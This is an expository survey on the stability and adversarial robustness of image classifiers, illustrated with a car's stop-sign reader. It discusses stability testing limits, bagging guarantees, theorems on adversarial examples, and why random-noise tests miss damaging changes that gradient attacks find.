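### Finite data and limited computing

Computers store only finitely many values, so in principle an auditor could try every possible example. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, worked out how much this helps when computing is limited. They set a budget B, the total number of examples the auditor can feed to the learning rule over all training runs.

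Suppose a trap could be at any of M values. For each value, the probability that a stable rule passes and the auditor never tries that value is at most the earlier limit, for example 11%. The auditor can try at most B values, so every audit leaves at least M − B untried. Summing the probabilities over all M values shows that the power is at most the earlier limit multiplied by M/(M − B). If the auditor can try half the values, the limit doubles from 11% to 22%. It disappears only if the auditor can try eight-ninths of them.

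Luo and Barber conclude that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method of certifying stability that works for every learning rule. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^2466 possible values, and no computing budget could search a meaningful fraction of them.

The result also covers classification with only a few possible labels. An auditor can easily try both labels of a sign reader, so the trap has to be in the picture, and unlabelled pictures also help to find it. The exponent becomes approximately the total number of pictures, labelled or not, divided by n. A large stock of unlabelled street photographs would therefore loosen this limit, though it is not known how close any actual test could come to it.

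Limited computing also matters because a randomised rule might be unstable only for certain random seeds. An auditor who can do only one full-size training run again faces the 11% limit for α = δ = 0.1, however much data they have.

There may be ways around these limits. Kim and Barber suggest testing a weaker property, stability on the dataset the analyst has, where only the next example is random. This would be enough for some leave-one-out methods, but Kim and Barber don't settle whether it is easier to test. Luo and Barber suggest studying systems that are only partly black boxes, such as a complicated program that extracts features from a picture, followed by a simple regression that is easy to analyze.

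### Building stability in

A supplier can avoid the testing problem by changing the learning rule so that it is stable by design. The best-known method is bagging, which Leo Breiman proposed in 1996. It draws many random samples, or bags, from the training set, trains a classifier on each, and averages their outputs. If each classifier in a sign reader outputs 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for "something else", the average is the share of classifiers that output 1.

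Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that this works for every learning rule whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, including very unstable ones. If each bag contains a share p of the n training examples, the bagged rule is (ε, δ)-stable whenever

δ · ε² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

This formula assumes infinitely many bags. With 1,000 training examples, bags of half that size and δ = 0.1, it gives ε ≈ 0.05. So for any sign, at most 10% of the training examples would shift the share of votes by more than about five percentage points if removed one at a time. The guarantee holds for every training set and every input, even one that looks nothing like the training data.

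The argument depends on how much influence there is to share out. Take one sign and one training set. The votes vary from bag to bag, and because each lies between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 1/4. Removing an example has the same effect as discarding all the bags that contain it. This changes the average a lot only if the votes depend strongly on whether that example is in the bag. If the examples enter the bags independently, the parts of the variance that they individually account for can't add up to more than the total. A few examples may be very influential, but a thousand can't all be. The average squared change is therefore at most p/(4n(1 − p)). Dividing this by ε² limits the share of examples whose removal causes a change larger than ε. (When every bag has the same size, a small correction turns n into n − 1.)

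Bagging can still leave a prediction heavily dependent on a single training example. Soloff and colleagues describe a rule that outputs 1 for any input it saw in training and 0 for everything else. If each bag contains half the data, the bagged output for a training input is 0.5, and removing that input from the training data lowers it to 0. Their guarantee permits this because, for 1,000 training examples, it allows at most one whose removal changes a given prediction by 0.5. Limiting the effect of even the most influential example would require each bag to contain a very small fraction of the data.

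The guarantee is also weaker in practice, because a supplier can train only a finite number of classifiers. For 1,000 examples, about 2,950 bags are enough to guarantee that removing an example changes the output by more than 0.1 for at most 20% of the examples. Soloff and colleagues acknowledge that keeping roughly the ideal level of stability requires a number of bags comparable to the number of examples, which is usually unrealistic. But their bound covers every possible learning rule, so a particular rule may need far fewer bags.

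Each classifier also sees only part of the data, which may make it less accurate. Larger bags reduce this problem but weaken the guarantee. With bags that hold 90% of the data instead of 50%, ε triples from 0.05 to 0.15. A better analysis would not improve these numbers much, because Soloff and colleagues construct a rule for which the guarantee is close to the best possible. For large n, it could lower the required value of δ · ε² by a factor of about three at most.

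A car also has to turn the share of votes, which is a score, into a decision. If removing a training example lowers the share from 51% to 49%, the label flips even though the score is stable. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes this as an unavoidable weakness of hard decision boundaries.

*Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* discusses a remedy from *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024). When the scores are nearly tied, the classifier returns every label that a small change in the scores could make the clear winner. Combined with bagging, this provably stabilizes any classifier. The sign reader would then sometimes return "stop sign or something else", and the supplier would have to decide what the car does when that happens.

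### Other kinds of averaging

*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the bagging guarantee to the removal of several examples at once. Barber and Samworth (2026) prove a more general bound in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*. It covers any method that averages a rule's output over randomly altered versions of its data, and any kind of disturbance the user wants protection from. The bound depends only on how the averaging and the disturbance interact, so it holds for any original rule with bounded outputs. For bagging and removed examples, it reproduces the formula of Soloff and colleagues.

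The new result also covers corrupted data. Suppose the training data are 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, and someone replaces one of them, chosen at random, with another number in that range. The user protects the rule by averaging its output over many copies of the data with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the bound of Barber and Samworth limits the typical (root-mean-square) change in the output to about 0.02. But this noise is as large as the whole range of the data, and it may hide what the rule was supposed to learn. With ten corrupted numbers, the same bound is far above 1, so it doesn't limit the change in outputs that lie between 0 and 1.

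Privacy methods also hide the influence of individual records, but Barber and Samworth show that the stability guarantees derived from them are much weaker than their own. When each bag contains half the data, the privacy argument limits the average squared change to 0.25, however large the training set is. Their own bound for 1,000 examples is 0.00025. They leave open how much averaging reduces performance.

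Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization*, propose choosing the noise to suit the data, and using a diffusion model (a model that learns to turn noise into realistic data) when nobody knows how the data arose. Their theory offers little assurance. The main theorem depends on how sensitive the original rule is, which the user of a black box doesn't know. Their corollary for outputs between 0 and 1 requires the permitted change multiplied by δ to be at least 1. Since δ is at most 1, the permitted change must be at least 1, and such outputs can never differ by more than that anyway.

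### Checking the training run

Another possibility is to look inside the training run and prove something about it. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) follow the training of a neural network step by step. For each of the network's parameters, their program keeps a set that is certain to contain every value the parameter could have reached if someone had replaced up to k training examples. At the end, the program calculates how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, can vary over the values in these sets.

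This method can't miss the hidden example, because the calculation covers every permitted replacement, including ones that no auditor would think of trying. However, the auditor needs the training code and the data, and the certificate applies only to one dataset and fixed random choices.

To extend their certified bound to other datasets from the same source, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker calculate how quickly it can worsen as more examples change. They use this to bound the expected gap between a network's errors on its training data and on new data. With their default settings and 95% confidence, going from one dataset to the source multiplies the bound by about 3.9, whatever the size of the dataset.

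The experiments covered a small network for handwritten digits and the final classification layers of larger image and language models. The bounds were much tighter than earlier ones backed by a comparable proof. However, the computed sets of possible parameters are larger than necessary, and the excess grows with network depth and training length. For a deep network that a supplier trains from scratch, the bound could easily become too loose to be informative.

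### How much retrained classifiers differ

A monthly retraining changes far more than one example. The supplier adds new data, drops some old data and probably uses a new random seed. Bagging largely removes the effect of the seed. The vote shares of two ensembles of 1,000 bags each, trained on the same data with different seeds, typically differ by at most about two percentage points. But none of the guarantees above covers an entirely new training set.

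Accuracy figures can hide these differences, since two equally accurate classifiers may make different mistakes. When about equally accurate classifiers give different answers in individual cases, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on the usual test data but behave differently elsewhere.

For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained dozens of copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. A buyer could not have used the usual test to tell which copy would cope better with a bad camera.

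The average rate of disagreement can also be misleading. Suppose that 98% of signs always get the same answer, while the answer for the other 2%, perhaps the faded ones, is a coin toss in every retraining. Two versions then disagree on only 1% of signs on average, but the owner of a faded sign gets an arbitrary answer each month. Finding such signs requires retraining repeatedly and comparing the answers for each sign. Even if 20 independent retrainings all give the same answer for a sign, they show only, at 95% confidence, that the probability of a retraining giving a different answer is below about 14%.

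### A version or a procedure

Comparing two finished versions takes much less work than auditing the procedure that made them. The supplier can run both on 299 randomly chosen street photographs, which don't need labels. If the versions agree on all 299, then with 95% confidence they disagree on fewer than 1% of such photographs. The limits that Kim and Barber proved do not apply here, because this conclusion does not cover the next training run.

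If a supplier trains a classifier once and never changes it, an audit should examine that version. The audit report should identify the exact parameter file, since a retrained model with the same name is a different model. A stability guarantee for the training procedure would add little for a customer who only uses this one classifier.

A supplier that retrains every month needs audits of both its training procedure and each new version. An audit of one version soon goes out of date, and an audit of the procedure isn't enough because a stable procedure may reliably produce bad classifiers. The auditor can check once that the procedure has stability built in, for example by reading the code that draws the bags and averages the votes. Each new version then needs an accuracy test and a comparison with the previous one.

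Repeated testing also requires larger tests. Suppose that every monthly version has a true failure rate of 1%, and that a version passes if it reads 299 randomly chosen signs without an error. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so over a year there is about a 46% chance that at least one passes. To reduce the yearly risk to 5%, the supplier would have to test each version on 543 signs.

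## Is sensitivity to small input changes unavoidable?

The limits described so far concern training procedures, and none of them implies that a sticker must fool a trained classifier. Theorems about altered inputs show either that accurate classifiers must be sensitive to small changes on certain kinds of data, or that a certain way of choosing a network can produce a sensitive one. None of these theorems applies to every accurate classifier of real road signs.

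### A mark that gives the label away

In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) asked why training produces neural networks that are easy to fool even when a stable network exists for the same task. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Its architecture is the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. Their theorem is about ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero.

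The sign reader can illustrate the proof. Suppose the camera records two numbers for each object, its redness and the strength of a faint printer's mark. Redness determines the label, but as it falls towards zero, the labels alternate between "stop sign" and "something else" at shorter and shorter intervals. The mark has the same tiny strength on every stop sign, and no other object has it.

A network can get every training and test example right by using the mark and ignoring redness, but an attacker can then defeat it by wiping off the mark. A small network can't also use redness as a backup. With one hidden layer of ten neurons, its output along the redness scale consists of at most 11 straight pieces. Each piece crosses the decision threshold at most once, so the network's answer changes at most 11 times. If the sample contains 1,000 objects whose labels alternate along the scale, the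 network gets at least 494 of them wrong once the marks are gone.

The full theorem covers inputs of two or more numbers between 0 and 1 and ReLU networks with at least one hidden layer. There is an infinite family of labelling functions and, for each function and any attack size ε, an infinite family of data distributions with the following property. Choose any architecture with hidden layers of N_1, …, N_(L−1) neurons, any failure probability p and any positive whole number q. Draw r training examples and s test examples independently, where

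r + s ≥ C · max{p^(−3), (q · (N_1 + 1) ⋯ (N_(L−1) + 1))^(3/2)}

and C is a fixed constant. With probability above 1 − p, three things are then true:

- Some network with this architecture labels all r + s examples correctly and minimises the training loss, for any loss that is zero only when the outputs equal the labels.
- Every network with this architecture gets at least q of the examples wrong after one and the same change, which is smaller than ε and affects at most two of the input numbers.
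- A network with a different architecture labels all the examples correctly and still does so after sufficiently small changes.

The same data distribution prevents networks of any architecture from being both accurate and stable, whatever the training method, provided the sample is large enough for that architecture. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, can make a network of fixed size more stable on these problems only by making it less accurate.

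But an engineer can choose the architecture after seeing how much data there is, and the theorem applies only if the data vastly outnumber the neurons. The conditions in the proof make C about four million, so the theorem requires about 144 million examples for ten hidden neurons and q = 1, and about four trillion for two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With ten neurons, the share of examples guaranteed to be unstable is never more than one in 144 million. The constants are probably larger than necessary, since the argument about alternating labels works for much smaller samples. Even so, we can learn little from the formula about a network with millions of neurons and a few million training pictures.

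The stable network in the proof is hardly practical. It ignores the mark and uses a separate group of neurons for each stretch of the redness scale, so it must grow with the data. For 144 million examples, half of them for training, and p = 1/2, the construction uses more than 10^23 neurons. Removing the mark doesn't change the network's output, but its stability is guaranteed only for changes in redness of up to about 10^(−59).

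The mark is more realistic than these numbers. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that a network can succeed by using a feature that correlates well with the label but is easy to disturb. That may well happen with real photographs, and a tester can look for it.

### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Stable networks are of little use if no algorithm can find them. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied this problem in a 2022 paper. Their theorem does not cover classification, and its scope is much narrower than the University of Cambridge suggested when it announced the paper as evidence that AI in general has inherent limitations.

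Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* considers the reconstruction of an image from too few measurements, as in a magnetic resonance scanner. Many images fit the measurements, and a standard method is to choose one with a small sum of absolute values. The paper's theorem is about networks meant to reproduce that method's answer. For every whole number K from 3 upwards, there is a class of such problems for which accurate networks exist, but no algorithm can compute one correct to K digits with a guaranteed probability above one half. Some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, though it may need arbitrarily many training examples. K − 2 digits are possible with a fixed number of examples.

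For example, suppose the task is to find two numbers with a_1·x_1 + a_2·x_2 = 1 and the smallest possible |x_1| + |x_2|. If a_1 is slightly larger than a_2 and both are close to 1, the solution is close to (1, 0). If a_2 is slightly larger, it is close to (0, 1). If both are exactly 1, any weighted average of the two is a solution. An algorithm can read any number of digits of a_1 and a_2, but it has to stop at some point and answer. If it has read only 1.000… for both, later digits could still make either solution the correct one, and its answer is at least 0.7 away from one of them.

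How much the missing digits matter depends on K. For K = 10, algorithms can still compute a network that is correct to eight digits, which is plenty for a medical image. For K = 3, only one digit is easy to get. In an experiment with K = 3, Colbrook reports errors of about 0.003 for two kinds of network, compared with a target of 0.001, and more precise data did not reduce them. However, the preprint version of the paper, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, proves that algorithms can compute stable and accurate networks under conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging.

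Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove a related result for classification. For some labelling functions, no algorithm that reads the training examples to finite precision is guaranteed a probability above one half of computing the outputs of a network that nearly minimises the loss. The proof again uses objects with a faint mark, and no finite number of digits can distinguish every faint mark from none. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss for a certain small network, but the result concerns the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An algorithm may still be able to approximate the function the network computes.

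These results all limit the search for a network. Once a supplier has one, a tester can examine it without repeating the search.

### Perfect scores on unstable data

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the tester's problem. It constructs two networks with the same architecture and zero error on all the training and test data. One gives unstable answers on nearly half of the data, while the other is robust on all of it.

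Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, with n at least 2. Half of the data are stop signs, which sit at the corners of a cube. Every coordinate of a corner is 1/√n or −1/√n, so all the corners are at distance 1 from the centre. The other objects are also at distance 1 from the centre, but outside a larger cube that is 1 + ε times as wide. Any cube between these two sizes separates the classes perfectly.

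The unstable network outputs "stop" for exactly the points in the smaller cube, including its surface, so all the stop signs lie on the decision boundary. After a small random change, a stop sign stays inside the cube only if all n coordinates move inwards, which has probability 1/2^n. The output therefore stays the same for one random change in four when n = 2, and for one in 1,024 when n = 10.

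By the theorem, for any q between 0 and 1/2, a sample of size M contains at least (1/2 − q) · M unstable points, rounded down, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2q²M). For M = 10,000 and q = 0.05, this means at least 4,500 unstable points with probability at least 1 − exp(−50), so an exception is practically impossible. The unstable points are the stop signs, which make up half of the distribution, and the formula only bounds the probability that their share of the sample falls more than q below one half.

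The robust network uses a cube 1 + ε/2 times as wide as the smaller one. It labels the same data correctly, and for any α below ε/2, no input change of length up to α/√n alters any of its answers.

Bastounis and colleagues emphasise that the weights and biases of the two networks can be arbitrarily close. (A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum.) This is true but less alarming than it sounds, because they make the difference small by multiplying all the weights and biases by a small number, which doesn't move the decision boundary. For ReLU neurons, the relevant biases of the two networks still differ by a factor of 1 + ε/2, or 5% if ε is 0.1, however small the multiplier is.

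The same rescaling shows why some popular remedies fail, such as penalising large weights during training or limiting how quickly a network's score can change with the input. The weights and the rate of change can both be made arbitrarily small while the stop signs stay exactly on the boundary, because the last step only checks whether the score has reached a threshold.

A tester could not detect the problem from training or test loss, which is zero for both networks. But a single small random change to a stop sign almost always flips the unstable network's answer. With n = 10, if a tester disturbs ten stop signs once each, all ten answers flip with probability 99%. A verifier also could not certify robustness at any of these points, because no positive distance is safe. The problem is visible even in the score, which is exactly at the threshold for every stop sign.

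Bastounis and colleagues call instability inevitable in the name of their theorem, but this part proves only that an unstable minimiser exists, not that training would find it. Every cube size between the two limits gives zero error, and only the smallest produces the worst network. They are right that the loss does not steer an algorithm away from that network. They suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy, though checking every small change to an input with many coordinates may take too much computing. Instability can also be much harder to detect in real classifiers than in this one, because random noise may not change their outputs even where a carefully chosen change would.

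### A certificate for every example so far

The theorem also covers the robust network, which fails in the same way as the first if all the stop signs move out to the corners of its own, wider cube. This result is about other data distributions, and a similar result holds for any classifier, since one can always imagine data that lie on its decision boundary.

The last part of the theorem is more relevant to certification because only some of the corners move. The network has a valid robustness certificate for each stop sign at an unmoved corner, but none for a stop sign at a moved corner. If the sample contains no moved corners, every example in it has a certificate, but the network may still be unstable at the next stop sign.

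Let k be the number of moved corners. The theorem does not state a range for k, but a cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners, so k can be anything from 1 to 2^n. Each corner has probability 1/2^(n+1), because the stop signs make up half of the data. The next input is unstable with probability k/2^(n+1), which is at most one half. A sample of M inputs misses all the moved corners with probability (1 − k/2^(n+1))^M.

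With n = 20 and M = 10,000, the sample has a 99.5% chance of missing a single moved corner, but the risk for the next input is then only about one in 2.1 million. If 628 corners have moved, the risk is 0.03% and the sample has a 5% chance of missing them all. If half of the corners have moved, the risk is 25% and the sample is virtually certain to contain some of them.

The formula is the same as for a test without failures. If each of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs has a certificate, then with 95% confidence the risk that the next input has none is below 0.03%. The classifier must not depend on those inputs, so in practice they should come from a separate test set. The bound does not depend on the dimension.

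Bastounis and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that minimising the risks requires certifying the network on a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. This is correct if the goal is to rule out even a single moved corner, which takes about 6.3 million examples at 95% confidence when n = 20. But the risk from a single moved corner shrinks exponentially with n. To keep the risk below a fixed level such as 0.03%, 10,000 examples are enough whether n is 20 or 20,000.

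The old certificates also remain valid, since each covers only its own input. If the car can compute a certificate for each sign as it drives, it will find none for the sign at a moved corner and can treat the answer with caution.

### When the data fill the space

Both constructions depend on carefully placed data. Other arguments work without it and apply to every classifier, whatever its architecture or training. They use concentration of measure, the property of high-dimensional spaces that almost all points are close to any set that takes up a reasonable share of the space.

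Shafahi and colleagues gave a version for pictures in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2019). Each picture is represented by n brightness values between 0 and 1, and we first suppose that all such pictures are equally likely. A classifier labels each picture "stop" or "something else". At least one label covers no more than half of the pictures, and we can suppose that it is "stop". B is the set of pictures labelled "something else".

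The proof starts from a known theorem about n independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If a set of points has probability at least 1/2, then the points within distance t of it have probability at least Φ(t), the probability that one such number is below t. This probability is smallest when the set is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. A point's distance from that set depends only on the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary, so the bound is the same for every n.

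Replacing each normal number z with Φ(z) gives a picture whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as required. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so two points at distance t become pictures at most 0.4 · t apart. The normal points that become members of B have probability at least 1/2. The points within distance 2.5 of these have probability at least Φ(2.5), or about 99.4%, and they all become pictures within distance 1 of B. So at most about 0.6% of all pictures are labelled "stop" and lie more than distance 1 from every picture with the other label.

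A change of length 1 is less visible in a picture with more pixels, although the number of pixels does not affect the 0.6%. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If the change is spread evenly, it alters each value by 0.018, or fewer than five of the 255 steps on the usual scale. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by less than one step. Two random pictures are typically about 23 apart at the smaller size and 158 apart at the larger.

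In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues used a similar argument that starts from the classifier's mistakes, for data on high-dimensional spheres. In the cube, if a classifier mislabels 1% of all pictures, then at least 57% are within distance 1 of a mistake, and 99.6% are within distance 2. On such data, a low error rate gives hardly any protection against an attacker who can make small changes.

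These arguments prove that vulnerable inputs exist, but they don't provide a way to find them. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, treats existence and search as separate questions and notes that a model may have many vulnerable inputs that a particular attack does not find efficiently.

### Real pictures take up very little of the space

Almost all of the pictures in this argument look like television static. To apply it to real stop signs, Shafahi and colleagues assume a limit, U, on how densely the pictures of a class are packed. No region of the cube can contain more than U times the share of stop signs it would contain if they were spread evenly. Then at most U · 0.6% of stop signs are both correctly labelled and more than distance 1 from the other label. For U = 1, almost all stop signs are vulnerable or misclassified. Once U is above about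 164, the bound exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no information at this distance.

For real pictures, U is likely to be extremely large. Suppose stop signs used only half the range of each of the 3,072 brightness values. U would then be at least 2^3072, or about 10^925, and the theorem would impose no limit until the allowed change reached a length of about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random pictures. Real photographs are far more restricted than this example assumes, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

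There is also a simpler reason to doubt that the theorem applies. The theorem holds for every way of labelling pictures, including the way people label them. So if small changes to a photograph rarely alter what people see in it, real photographs cannot be spread out as the theorem requires.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a region of very small volume. They also prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart. The separation is needed because two thin sheets of data have small volume but could lie almost on top of each other.

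In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between differently labelled pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Any two training pictures with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some brightness value, while the usual attacks on this collection change each value by at most 0.031.

If pictures with different labels are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both robust and accurate by giving each input the label of the closest of all possible real pictures. A real picture changed by less than r is less than r from the original and more than r from any real picture with another label, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

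That classifier would need access to every possible real picture, though. One built from only a training set can still mislabel new photographs, and copying the label of the closest training picture works poorly on CIFAR-10. The distances were also measured on a finite collection, and some photographs outside it may be much closer together. Yang and colleagues have good evidence that a robust classifier could exist for such pictures, but the definition gives no practical way to train one.

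### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that a classifier may have to give up some accuracy to become robust. Their example can also be told with stop signs, which make up half of the objects to be classified. An octagonal outline, which no small change can alter, appears on 95% of the stop signs and 5% of the other objects. Each picture also contains thousands of faint hints, each slightly stronger on average for stop signs than for other objects. A single hint is nearly useless, but all of them together reveal the label almost perfectly.

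An attacker can shift every hint by a tiny amount, so that the hints on a stop sign look exactly like those on another object. To classify an attacked octagonal stop sign correctly, the classifier must answer "stop" when it sees an octagon with the wrong hints. Without an attack, the same combination comes from octagonal objects that are not stop signs, so "stop" is a mistake. The combination appears on 95% of attacked stop signs and 5% of other objects that have not been attacked, a ratio of 19 to 1. For the remaining combinations of outline and hints, the ratio is the same or less favourable.

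In this example, accuracy under attack can therefore be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack, however much data or computing it uses. One that uses only the outline gets 95% right with or without an attack.

A similar conflict is unavoidable when a scanner takes too few measurements. Two quite different images can then produce almost the same measurements. As *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* explains, a method that recovers both images must turn a tiny difference in the measurements into a large difference in the result. A more stable method must get at least one of the images wrong. In one of the paper's experiments, a fairly stable network trained on images of ellipses almost entirely washed out a kind of detail absent from its training images.

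For ordinary photographs, nobody has proved that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Yang and colleagues conclude from the distances they measured that the conflict is not inherent in the usual image collections, and they attribute the loss of accuracy seen in practice to current training methods. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, while their most robust network got 74% right under a standard set of attacks. They predicted that larger networks and more data would slowly raise this figure to a plateau near 90%. From a small trial, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer showed the original object.

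## Can testing show that a trained classifier is robust?

No theorem shows whether a particular sign reader is fragile, so its supplier has to examine the classifier itself, and testing is the obvious way to start. A tester can add random noise to pictures, search for a small change that alters the classifier's answer, or collect pictures from the streets where the car will drive. Suppliers may present any of these tests as evidence of robustness, but each supports a different claim.

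### Random noise

A picture made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. Suppose the classifier's answer changes at a flat boundary at distance e from the picture. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can cross it with a change of length e. A tester who doesn't know can sample random points from a ball of radius r > e around the picture and check whether any are across the boundary.

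Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that this almost never happens when n is large. The boundary slices a cap off the ball. Let c be the point on the boundary closest to the picture. By Pythagoras, the flat side of the cap is a disc around c with radius √(r² − e²), and no point of the cap is farther from c than that. So the cap fits inside half of a smaller ball with centre c and radius √(r² − e²). Volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of the radius, so a random change crosses the boundary with probability at most

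½ · (1 − e²/r²)^(n/2).

For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072. If the noise can be five times as long as the shortest damaging change, the bound is ½ · 0.96^1536, or about 3 in 10^28.

Noise is ineffective because its length is spread over all n = 3,072 directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. Noise of length r typically moves the picture only r/√n, or about r/55, in that direction. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already shown that for linear classifiers, the noise a classifier can withstand exceeds the smallest damaging change by a factor proportional to √n. Here, noise must be about 55 times as long as the shortest damaging change to flip the answer one time in six.

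An example from Fawzi and colleagues shows how misleading tests with random noise can be. Each picture contains either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is made very slightly brighter if the line is vertical and very slightly darker if it is horizontal. A classifier that adds up the pixel values gets every picture right without using the line's direction. Suppose the pictures have 56 by 56 pixels with values between about 0 and 1, and the shift is 0.002. Shifting every pixel back by slightly more than 0.002, about half a step on the usual 255-step scale, then flips the answer. Random noise has to change a typical pixel by about 29 steps to flip the answer one time in six.

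### What happened with real networks

Sutton and colleagues also ran the comparison on trained networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They attacked each correctly classified picture by changing it along the gradient, the direction in which a small change increases the network's loss fastest. They tried 256 lengths of change and recorded the shortest that made the network misclassify the picture. They then took the pictures on which the attack had worked and applied 2,000 random changes of up to two, five and ten times that length. They counted a picture as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 changes made the network misclassify it.

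They did the same with small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and German traffic signs. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they used two ready-made networks and 20,480 pictures. The table gives the results on pictures the networks had not trained on. In the first three rows, each figure is a median over several pairs of classes.

| Pictures | Numbers per picture | Accuracy | Attack works | Noise works, up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
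|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The traffic-sign case is the closest match to our sign reader. The attack worked on about three quarters of the signs. Testing those signs with noise alone, at up to twice the attack's length, would have revealed a problem with only about one in 280 of them.

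Still, noise succeeded far more often than the flat-boundary formula allows. Trying 2,000 changes makes a success at most 2,000 times as likely as trying one. Even allowing for that, the formula gives at most 0.02% for CIFAR-10 with noise of up to ten times the attack's length, while the observed rate was 41%. At five times the length, the formula gives practically zero, and the observed rate was 2.6%.

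Part of the explanation is probably that the attack was weak. It tried only one direction per picture, so a shorter change in another direction might have fooled the network. This was certainly true for some pictures, because noise no longer than the attack also fooled it. The formula is extremely sensitive to errors in the measured distance. If the true distance to a flat boundary were 61% of the measured one, the tenfold noise would have an even chance of fooling the network at least once in 2,000 tries. For the fivefold noise to have the same chance, the true distance would have to be 31% of the measured one.

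Real boundaries are also not flat. They may bend towards the picture or pass close to it on several sides, which gives noise more chances to cross. The experiment can't separate this effect from the weakness of the attack. In one example from Sutton and colleagues, the tenfold noise fooled the network about a picture of a cat in 83 of 2,000 tries. A single flat boundary at 31% of the measured distance would explain that, but so might a curved one. The noise was also large, changing some pixel values by more than the whole range from black to white.

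Noise works as a test when pictures are extremely close to the boundary. It immediately exposed the network of Bastounis and colleagues whose stop signs were exactly on the boundary. Sutton and colleagues study a less extreme case, in which the two classes fill the two halves of a ball of radius 1 and the classifier separates them with a flat cut through the middle. Noise drawn from a ball of the same radius flips a quarter of the answers in any dimension. Measured perpendicular to the cut, the noise is larger than the point's distance from the cut half the time, and it points toward the cut half the time. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the share of flipped answers shrinks exponentially with the dimension. A small margin can therefore make a classifier look robust when tested with noise, even though an attacker can still cross the margin easily.

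A noise test does support a claim about noise, just as a test with random stickers supports a claim about stickers chosen in the same way. That may be enough for an engineer worried about electronic interference in the camera, provided the artificial noise resembles the real interference. Sutton and colleagues extend their criticism to defences based on noise, but randomised smoothing doesn't depend on the noise happening to produce the damaging change, because it certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

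### Searching for a damaging change

A tester has to search for the worst case. The usual attack computes the gradient, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. If a step leaves the perturbation set, the attack moves back to the nearest allowed picture. It may restart from several slightly different pictures in case the first search gets stuck. Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient points along the shortest route to a flat boundary, so a single direction is enough in that case, but attacking a deep network usually takes many steps.

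If the attack succeeds, the tester has proved that the classifier is not robust at that picture. Anyone can check this by running the classifier on the altered picture, without knowing how the tester found it. If the attack fails, the tester knows only that the changes it tried, a tiny fraction of the perturbation set, were harmless.

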